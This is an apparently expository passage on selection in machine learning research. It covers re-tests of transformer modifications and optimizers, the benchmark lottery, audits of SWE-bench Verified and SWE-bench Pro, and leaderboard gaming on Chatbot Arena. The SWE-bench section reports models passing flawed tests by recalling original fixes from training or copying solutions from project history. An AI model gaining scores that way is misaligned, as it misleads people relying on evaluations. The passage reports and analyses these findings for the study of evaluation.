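Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known early re-test, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, which rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their standard model had 223 million weights. For each change they kept the tasks and hyperparameters fixed, with a few exceptions, and held either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant. They scored the models on predicting held-out text, three language tasks and English-to-German translation.

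Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Some of the helpful ones were minor, such as a different activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input). Others made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase used for the test. A poor reimplementation can make a good method fail, so the team asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

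A harder objection is that a new method may need its own hyperparameters. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which had performed worse than the standard model under the shared settings. According to a later team at Tencent, 23 of the 25 still performed worse. The same team says about five of the more than 40 changes in the whole 2021 study gave a meaningful improvement.

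Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 19 modified transformers, each with 1.2 billion weights, on about 23 billion tokens and averaged the scores on twelve language benchmarks. They used the same training recipe for all the models, without tuning it for any particular modification. Three runs of the standard model with different seeds averaged 48.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

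Six of the 19 modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the standard model, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. With 19 comparisons, some gains will look convincing by chance. If none of the modifications did anything, the probability of at least one false success at the usual 5 percent level would be about 62 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Two improvements survived it:

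- Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points.
- HybridNorm, which moves some of the steps that rescale the network's signals, gained 0.7 points.

The team then tried larger models, with 3 billion weights. Softpick kept its gain, but HybridNorm broke down during training with all three seeds, at nearly the same point each time.

One survivor out of 19 probably understates how many modifications help, though. The team also trained six other promising modifications at the larger size, none of which had passed the strict correction. All six beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each gained more than it had at 1.2 billion weights. Because of the winner's curse, the gains should have shrunk, since the team had picked these candidates partly for their good scores. They may have grown because all of them were measured against a single run of the larger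 standard model, and an unlucky run would make every modification look better. If that run was typical, several of these changes do help, and the strict correction discarded real gains along with lucky ones.

The shared recipe also handicaps methods that need different settings. HyperConnections, one of the clear losers, had shown gains in its inventors' tests on much larger models, and Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version because their code could not accommodate the full one. They accept the shared recipe's limitations because, if each method were tuned separately, researchers could tune some methods harder than others, which is the problem they wanted to remove.

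### Re-tests of optimizers

Optimizers were re-tested in a similar way at about the same time as the early transformer study. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning and observed that most had been tested only in the paper that introduced them. They compared 15 popular ones on eight problems. Each optimizer had the same four tuning budgets, from a single run with default settings to 75 trial runs, and the same four schedules for changing the learning rate during training. After 53,760 runs, no optimizer was clearly best. Adam, the 2014 optimizer that AdamW builds on, remained competitive, and newer methods did not consistently beat it. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one.

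Three years later, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) blamed stalled progress on the lack of a convincing way to compare methods, and introduced AlgoPerf, a competition with fixed rules. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organizers measure how long it takes on the same hardware to reach a set level of performance on several tasks, including image recognition, translation and speech recognition. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the organizers of the first competition also used altered versions of the tasks to discourage entrants from tailoring their methods to the known versions.

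The latest results cover 13 submissions, each of which had to use one group of settings for all nine tasks. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report that Schedule-Free AdamW, an AdamW variant that needs no preset learning-rate schedule, came first, as it had in the earlier competition. It reached the target on six tasks. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, came sixth.

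The second-place entry was nominally a newer method called AdEMAMix, which adds a second, longer memory of past updates to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrants had set the phase-in to take 500,000 steps, but the tasks ran for between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the second memory was hardly used. The entry did well because it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the second memory came twelfth. If the entrants had published the second-place score in an ordinary paper and nobody had inspected the code, readers could have wrongly credited the second memory for the result.

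Whether Muon holds up depends on how much tuning each method gets. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings for each of four optimizers and computed a speed score, in which 1 roughly means reaching the targets in exactly the time allowed and higher is faster:

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all nine tasks | Best setting chosen separately for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a close relative of AdamW) | 0.99 | 1.51 |
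| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

The older method does slightly better when one setting must be used for every task, but Muon does much better when a team can afford to search separately for each task. The figures in the right-hand column are probably somewhat inflated, since each averages the best of 100 trials per task and therefore includes some luck. Large laboratories train expensive models of one kind and can pay for a search, so their situation favors Muon.

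Kasimbeg and colleagues summarize other recent comparisons, which mostly favor Muon over AdamW, although the best optimizer varies by task. Muon had much lower error than AdamW in models of physical systems, and it was the most consistent top performer on 17 tabular datasets. On language models, it did best in short training runs, but SOAP and Kron did better in longer ones.

### Whether adoption corrects the record

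The re-tests suggest that most published changes to architectures and optimizers lose their advantage in a shared setup. About five of 40 or more transformer changes kept it in a 2021 re-test, and between one and eight of 19 did in a 2026 re-test, depending on how strictly one counts. The re-tested methods had already attracted attention. Zhao and colleagues included only methods with public code or a detailed enough description, and Schmidt and colleagues chose their optimizers by popularity, so nobody has measured in this way how often obscure methods keep their advantage.

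Few methods are widely used. Schmidt and colleagues counted how often the titles and abstracts of preprints mentioned each optimizer. In 2020, optimizers outside the fifteen they considered popular received less than 4 percent of the mentions. Narang and colleagues similarly observed that the most widely used transformer models contained few of the many proposed changes.

If the few survivors are the good ones, adoption repairs much of the damage from publication bias. Copying can act as a second test. Suppose a team tries a published method once in its own setup and keeps it only if the result beats the team's usual score. A useless method passes half the time. If four teams do this in a row, each copying only what the previous one kept, a useless method passes all four tests one time in sixteen. A method with a real advantage of two standard deviations of the noise passes all four about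 91 percent of the time. The luck behind the original result doesn't help in these tests, provided the new teams use their own seeds and data.

In one case, the field copied changes that had passed an independent test. Narang and colleagues found that the SwiGLU activation function and RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization, both improved the transformer. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues used a standard model that contained both, because they had become part of the usual design of open language models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

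But SwiGLU and RMSNorm are also easy to add, and neither slows the model down; RMSNorm even makes training faster. Narang and colleagues found that an alternative to SwiGLU, GeGLU, was equally good, and the two differed by only 0.05 points in the 2026 tests, so performance cannot explain why SwiGLU became more common. Slowness can also keep a good method out of use. One of the changes that improved results in 2021, a more elaborate way of computing the model's output probabilities, made the model almost 40 percent slower.

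Adopters also skip the second test when they copy an entire open training script. Bell and Kampman distinguish repeating a result with the original code from checking its conclusion independently. Rerunning someone's script mostly does the first, and it reproduces any mistake in the comparison along with the result.

Citations are a poor substitute for testing a method. In McGreivy and Hakim's list, nine of the ten most cited articles used weak baselines, compared with 51 of the other 66. Impressive claims attract citations, and unfair comparisons make such claims easier to produce. But people can cite an article without using its method, and a user who measured the running time would soon find out if the comparison was unfair.

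How well adoption filters out bad methods therefore depends on how much the adopter would lose from a mistake. A team about to spend a large sum on a final training run has a strong reason to test a method at a smaller scale first, as the makers of the Portuguese models did with Muon. A student who needs a working baseline by next week has much less reason to. Adoption probably removes most of the useless methods that take extra computing time or effort, but it is much less likely to remove harmless additions or flaws that no adopter checks for. For the second premise, this means a high score gets a method noticed, while the computing time and effort it takes, its simplicity and the availability of code help determine whether it spreads.

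### Remedies in publishing

One proposal for making the published record less one-sided is to adopt registered reports from psychology, so that reviewers judge a machine learning study before anyone knows the outcome. Bell and Kampman add that early feedback would be valuable when experiments need a lot of computing. But much of machine learning is exploratory, and a team often can't say in advance which hyperparameters it will try, although it could commit to a search procedure and a budget. Several workshops at major conferences have accepted only preregistered studies, but Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that the practice has not caught on, and they suspect that the field's fast pace is part of the reason.

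Karl and colleagues argue for publishing negative results, including new methods that fail to beat the best existing one. Otherwise, several groups may spend time and computing on the same failed idea. The automated search by Ning and colleagues gives this argument some experimental support, since its agents did far worse without the log of earlier attempts. Lee expects language models to make such records more useful, because a model can search far more reports of failure than a person can read. He has not tested this, and he warns that publishing many failures without curation could do more harm than leaving them unpublished. A run may fail because the idea is wrong or only because somebody made an error, and often nobody can tell which.

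Conferences have made some room for negative results. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop on unexpected ones called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, and researchers in language processing have their own workshop. An online journal for negative results has seen little activity in recent years. A workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a paper in the main program, so these outlets only slightly reduce the incentive to leave failures unpublished.

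The third proposal concerns published errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the main conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques, with peer review and the same prestige as other papers. They point out that the largest conferences generally cannot force authors to withdraw a flawed paper and have no procedure for attaching a correction. In one of their examples, researchers claimed that their new optimizer improved on a standard one that they had not tuned properly. Another researcher noticed this and described it on Twitter, but never wrote a paper because he thought the community would not value it. In another case, a published critique of a well-known paper on image classifiers received 2 percent as many citations as the paper itself.

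When Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a refutations track in 2025, no major conference had one. ICLR came closest, since it lets anyone comment publicly on submissions during review, but these comments attract few readers and do not change the paper. A separate conference on reproducibility exists, but it is much less visible than the main ones. A refutations track would give critics a reason to pick famous targets and to exaggerate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest involving the criticized authors in the review and starting with a pilot.

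Open comparisons correct part of the problem even if conferences don't change what they accept. AlgoPerf publishes all 13 results, including those of the losing submissions. Schmidt and colleagues released the results of all their runs, so the inventor of a new optimizer can compare it with well-tuned baselines without rerunning them. Both help only with methods that somebody submits or selects for testing. Neither open comparisons nor the proposed conference reforms cover the experiments that companies run internally and never describe.

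## The benchmark lottery: how the choice of tests decides the winner

Even if researchers published every result and tuned every baseline fairly, they would still have to agree on which tests to use. According to the second premise, a recipe survives mainly because of its benchmark scores. But a method that leads on one benchmark often trails on another, so the choice of tests partly decides which method wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which named this effect, argues that factors other than real superiority can make a method look better, above all how well it suits the tests the field happens to have adopted.

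### Rankings that change with the tasks

Many benchmarks are suites, which combine several tasks and usually rank models by their average score. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings of four suites using only some of each suite's tasks. One was SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, for which they used the scores of more than 55 models from Narang and colleagues' re-test of the transformer. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Across those 70 choices, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

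Dehghani and colleagues found a similar result when they compared eleven models on Long Range Arena, a suite of tests for transformers that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any single task. It lost the lead to one rival when the researchers left out the spatial-reasoning task, and to another when they left out a task called ListOps.

"The Benchmark Lottery" compared 32 models on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the full suite, so a typical task ranked about one pair of models in five in the opposite order from the full suite. The best model was not the same across the suite's three groups of tasks (natural photographs, specialized images such as medical scans, and questions about the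 structure of a scene). On RL Unplugged, a suite in which agents learn from recorded behavior, the average correlation was about 0.5, though that analysis covered only seven methods.

### An example with three methods and four tasks

Suppose researchers test three methods on four tasks and get these scores:

| Method | Reading | Arithmetic | Translation | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
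| A | 82 | 80 | 81 | 61 | 76.0 |
| B | 76 | 77 | 76 | 79 | 77.0 |
| C | 72 | 76 | 90 | 68 | 76.5 |

Any of the three methods can win on a sensible-looking choice of tasks. Method B has the highest average over all the tasks. Without the coding task, A would win with 81.0, ahead of C with 79.3 and B with 76.3. Without the reading task, C would win with 78.0, ahead of B with 77.3 and A with 74.0.

How researchers combine the scores also matters. If they ranked the methods on each task and averaged the ranks, A would win with 1.75, against 2.00 for B and 2.25 for C. A plain average puts B ahead of A because it counts the size of each gap, and A beats B by a total of 14 points on three tasks but loses by 18 on coding. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging favors all-round methods over specialists, although a user who only needs translation would want C.

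### How the field settles on its tests

Researchers can in principle test on whatever they like, but reviewers often criticize a paper for leaving out a familiar benchmark or for not having the best score on it. Dehghani and colleagues say that authors therefore drift towards safe choices of benchmark. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE.

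GLUE was an unusual standard because seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits transformers particularly well. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different architectures for text, such as convolutional networks. They cannot test this, because nobody knows how well those alternatives would perform after the same years of work.

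Researchers also accumulate tricks for an established benchmark. They found that first training a model on one dataset improved its results on two of the other language tasks, and later papers used the same trick. A new kind of method that cannot use such tricks starts at a disadvantage. Separately, teams can inflate their scores by repeatedly using the same test examples.

Some areas have the opposite problem and lack an agreed benchmark. Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, choose among many datasets and measures, and in one case changing the measure changed how the same methods ranked. In research on Atari games, some papers use 49 games and others 57, and some end a round when the player loses a life while others wait until the game is over. Authors can therefore pick the setup in which their method looks best.

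A flawed common benchmark may distort the field's selection among recipes more than letting each team choose its own tests. When teams choose their own tests, the errors differ from paper to paper and partly cancel out as other teams try the method on their own tasks. A common benchmark makes comparisons easier, but a flawed one biases every comparison in the same direction, and the bias accumulates as teams copy one winner after another.

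### Search spaces that support opposite conclusions

A result can also reverse on the same benchmark if researchers change the search space, the range of hyperparameter settings they try for each method. This happened with the two lists of learning rates for plain gradient descent and momentum. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) suggest in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the search space may be the single most important factor behind the optimizer rankings published at the time.

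Adam shows how this works. Leaving out some minor corrections, it changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight. The change to each weight is then about (η/ε) · m, which is the momentum method with a learning rate of η/ε. Adam can therefore approximate momentum and, with enough tuning, should never do worse.

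Many comparisons of training methods leave Adam's ε at its tiny default value. When Choi and colleagues also tuned ε and other settings that are usually ignored, Adam and similar methods never did worse than momentum or plain gradient descent.

Cooper and colleagues reproduced both conclusions on one image-recognition task. Adam did worse than the simpler methods when they tuned only the learning rate, but all the optimizers reached essentially the same accuracy when they also tuned ε. Significance tests do not protect against this problem, because repeated runs show how much luck affects the results within one search space, not what a wider search would have found. Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which researchers draw a conclusion only if no other search within the same time budget could have led them to the opposite one. The rule guarantees consistency, but the conclusion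 may still be wrong.

Researchers comparing training methods can test only a small share of the possible settings, and they choose which ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists nine groups of settings to tune before using AdamW as a baseline, from the learning rate to the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update). Trying three values for each of nine settings in every combination would take 19,683 training runs.

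Several papers on new optimizers compared them with AdamW run on settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights. The new optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for many of these gains. Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, improving one setting at a time until no further change helped. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and with 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

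They also found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a comparison that gives both the same value handicaps at least one of them.

Extensive tuning does not guarantee agreement either. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another large comparison, AdEMAMix and Mars did better than Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The most heavily tuned runs in the other study used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars are good at averaging out the noise. Wen and colleagues call this an initial investigation, and they are explaining a disagreement with their own results. If they are right, the hardware a team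 uses affects which optimizer it will recommend, because larger clusters need larger batches to run at full capacity.

### When a few tasks are enough

Rankings are sometimes much more stable than the SuperGLUE results suggest. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, asked how few datasets would reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. They had results for 35 methods on 112 datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements. They described each dataset by features that do not depend on the competing methods and then tried several ways of picking a varied subset. With the best strategy, five datasets gave a ranking with a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. (This is Spearman's correlation, which also equals 1 for identical rankings.)

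Random subsets did well too. Gusev and Zaytsev report totals over subset sizes from 2 to 20, which correspond to the following average correlations with the full ranking:

| Field | Datasets | Methods | Random subsets | Best selection strategy | Datasets needed for a correlation of 0.90: typical / cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5 / 11 |
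| Text embeddings | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 5 to 6 / 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15 / more than 20 |

In recommender systems, no strategy clearly beat random choice, probably because the available descriptions of the datasets are little help in predicting which methods will do well on them.

A subset of tasks can preserve most of the ranking but change which method comes first. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is usually defined as 1 if the best method stays first on the subset, 1/2 if it drops to second, and so on. For text embeddings, the selection strategy with the highest overall correlation averaged only about 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.64 for random subsets. For recommender systems, random subsets averaged 0.93, so the best method usually stayed first even though the order below it was unstable. A few tasks can therefore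 separate good methods from bad ones, but they are less reliable for identifying the best method, which is what leaderboards are used for.

### When the lottery matters

The two sets of findings fit together if the risk of choosing the wrong winner depends on the contenders and the tasks. Suppose method A is better than method B by δ points on average over all the tasks that matter, and that A's lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of s. If researchers test both on k tasks picked at random, the probability that B comes out ahead is about

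Φ(−δ√k / s)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value.

With a true lead of 1 point, a spread of 5 points and four tasks, the weaker method wins 34 percent of the time. That risk falls to 2 percent if the true lead is 5 points, or if the researchers use 100 tasks. Specialized methods, which do very well on some tasks and badly on others, increase the spread. With a spread of 10 points and a true lead of 1 point, the weaker method wins 16 percent of the time even with 100 tasks.

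Gusev and Zaytsev derive a similar result by assuming that a method performs similarly on similar datasets. Their bound on the probability of ranking two methods in the wrong order falls exponentially with the square of the gap between them.

These calculations assume that researchers choose the tasks without favoring either method. Adding more tasks of the same kind to GLUE would not have reduced its bias towards transformers.

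The top methods in a field are often nearly tied. The re-tests of published transformer changes found mostly small differences, so many of the models in the SuperGLUE analysis were probably close in performance too. Choosing the worse of two nearly tied models loses little performance. But teams tend to copy the winner's whole recipe, so the choice of tasks can also determine which other traits spread.

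### SWE-bench and the replacement of benchmarks

Dehghani and colleagues describe the typical life cycle of a benchmark, in which researchers propose it, compete on it, eventually consider it solved or fight over tiny gains, and often replace it with a harder version. Benchmarks for AI coding agents have recently gone through this cycle quickly.

SWE-bench, from 2023, collects real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A model gets the description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It passes if the new code passes hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has stopped working.

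OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair and had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part in the review, and Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the 500 tasks still had errors. The benchmark was standard in announcements of new models for about 18 months.

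In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these, about 82 tasks. That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, and faulty tasks cause failures. But those 82 tasks alone are 16 percent of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

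The audited tasks had two main faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One description asked for a change in how a program reads Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three, so models that correctly fixed the described error often failed.

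A model can pass such tests by guessing what the original programmers did or by having seen it in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one task included, from memory, the software version that had introduced a parameter the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

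These faults changed what the benchmark selected for. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 percent, so the best models had little room left to improve by writing better code. Beyond that point, a recipe could gain mainly by training on more of the public code the tasks came from.

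OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

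Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score at most 70 percent. The model that scored 80.3 percent must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through incomplete fixes, good guesses or memory.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests because its models are among those that fail them, but others had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

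### Whether replacement changes what the field selects for

Replacing benchmarks often could weaken the field's selection of methods by changing the target before much progress accumulates. Whether it does depends on what successive benchmarks have in common.

Suppose a training recipe's score on a coding benchmark is the sum of its general coding ability and a quirk that helps only on that benchmark. The two vary independently between recipes, each with a standard deviation of 1. In every round, the field tries 100 variants, copies the best scorer and keeps the whole gain. The winner gains an average of 1.77 in ability and the same in the quirk. After ten rounds on one benchmark, both have risen by 17.7. If the field instead moves to an unrelated benchmark after every round, ability still rises by 17.7, but no quirk rises by more than 1.77. Replacing benchmarks therefore weakens selection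 for the quirks of any one benchmark without weakening selection for general ability.

This advantage disappears if the new benchmark shares the old one's quirks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take their tasks from the history of real software projects and grade them with tests written by the projects' programmers. Audits found the same two faults in both, so both favor a model that is good at guessing a programmer's unstated choices. Memorized answers seem to have mattered less on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI initially found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, which would remove more of the overlap.

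Gusev and Zaytsev's results also suggest that replacing a field's benchmark tasks with new ones of the same kind would probably often favor mostly the same methods. In time-series classification and text embeddings, different subsets of tasks gave similar overall rankings, though the evidence is weaker for recommender systems. However, the study compared subsets of fixed benchmarks, so the results may not hold for successive benchmarks when method developers have time to adapt to each one.

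Even if replacing faulty benchmarks works well, each one misdirects selection until somebody finds the fault. Both SWE-bench audits came after the best scores had passed 80 percent. OpenAI expects checks to become easier, because AI models can now inspect tests and failed attempts much more thoroughly. With earlier checks, the field would spend fewer rounds selecting for the wrong thing.

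## Leaderboard competition between laboratories

The companies that build the strongest AI models mostly keep their training recipes secret. Outsiders cannot rerun those recipes the way Zhao and colleagues reran published changes to the transformer, but they can compare the finished models. A public ranking can therefore select among secret recipes. A high rank brings a model's owner attention and customers, and the owner can use the same ranking to choose which of its own variants to release.

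### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a rating

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors write their own prompts, so a developer cannot prepare for a fixed list of questions. The site later took the name LMArena and now belongs to a company called Arena. In June 2026 Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

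The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players of games. Each model i has a strength β_i, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A program estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess. On that scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51 percent. The program can use common opponents to compare two models that have never faced each other. Each rating has a confidence interval, and since November 2025 Arena has also shown the best and worst rank each model could have given these intervals.

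People outside the laboratories follow the ranking too. The bank MUFG reprinted the top 40 models in April 2026 in *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Developers also cite the ranking in their announcements. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), for example, reports that the model scored 79 Elo points higher than its predecessor.

### Private tests and the Llama 4 case

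*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the ranking using data on 2 million battles, the Arena's term for its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once under code names and could then publish only the best one.

The Arena's published data leave out these private tests, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, using a script that prompted each anonymous model to identify itself and its developer. They traced 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found none from university laboratories. Meta's 27 all appeared in March, just before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that read images.

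These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them and 14 of the anonymous models could not be traced. Singh and colleagues also warn that the three months they studied coincided with Meta's launch, so their counts may be too low for companies that released less in that period.

Keeping the best of 27 variants is about 4.8 bits of selection, slightly more than the school-science team's sweep of twenty runs. Unlike in the sweep, the Arena's voters did the scoring, and the company saw the results in private.

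In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled, because the model they could download did not seem better than some that ranked below it. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, notes that Meta had probably entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The leaderboard's operators confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025), a software developer, reposted on his blog. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized for human preference. They also released more than 2,000 of its battles for inspection and promised to add the public version and tighten their rules.

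### Luck in the best of many variants

A company that tests many variants can gain from luck in the votes, from real differences between the variants, and from training on the conversations it collects. Some of these gains last longer than others.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

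LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the scores do not differ by more than expected noise. That is correct, but because the copies were identical, the whole difference had to be noise, and a company that picks the higher score still benefits from it.

This gain can be estimated from the standard error of a rating, which is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the Arena's minimum for listing a model, and 6 points after 3,000. The best of 27 equally good variants would on average score 2.0 standard errors above its true rating, or about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. LMArena's own analysis found a similar gain of around 11 points from 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

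Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains. They drew variants' ratings at random around an average of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew to 50. Their summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from 20. On average, the best of 10 variants scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 scores 1.87 above it, so the two figures imply very different spreads between variants, about 65 and 27 points. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and the mismatch supports that objection. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of the gain's size on the real leaderboard, though it is good evidence that the gain grows with the number of variants.

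The gain from lucky votes in private testing also shrinks after a model's release, because new visitors' votes do not depend on the earlier ones. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then receives 9,000 new ones, about a quarter of the gain remains. But at the time, the operators published a score after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so the gain was still there on launch day, when rankings attract the most attention.

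### Real differences between variants

Developers usually finish a project with several versions that are good at different things. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well on the company's internal measures. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

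The real part of a variant's advantage remains when new votes come in after release. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 1,000 votes. By the formula for the winner's curse, the highest-scoring variant would finish about 46 points above the average one. About 35 of those points would be real, and the other 11 would disappear after release.

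LMArena sees no harm in the part of a score gain that comes from choosing a better model. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. The argument is sound to the extent that voters can recognize a better answer. But a company that can run 27 tests still has more candidates to choose from than a university that enters one model, and in Singh and colleagues' second simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

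### Training on the leaderboard's own data

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all prompts and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. A developer with more variants on Arena also receives more prompts. When Cohere, where most of these researchers work, went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

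Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 percent counting near-copies.

To see how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained a Cohere base model with 7 billion weights in three runs of equal length, which differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest was Cohere's own data on following instructions, languages, mathematics and code. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

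| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while the knowledge score fell slightly. If that gain carried over to human votes, it would raise the model's rating by about 200 points, far more than luck could.

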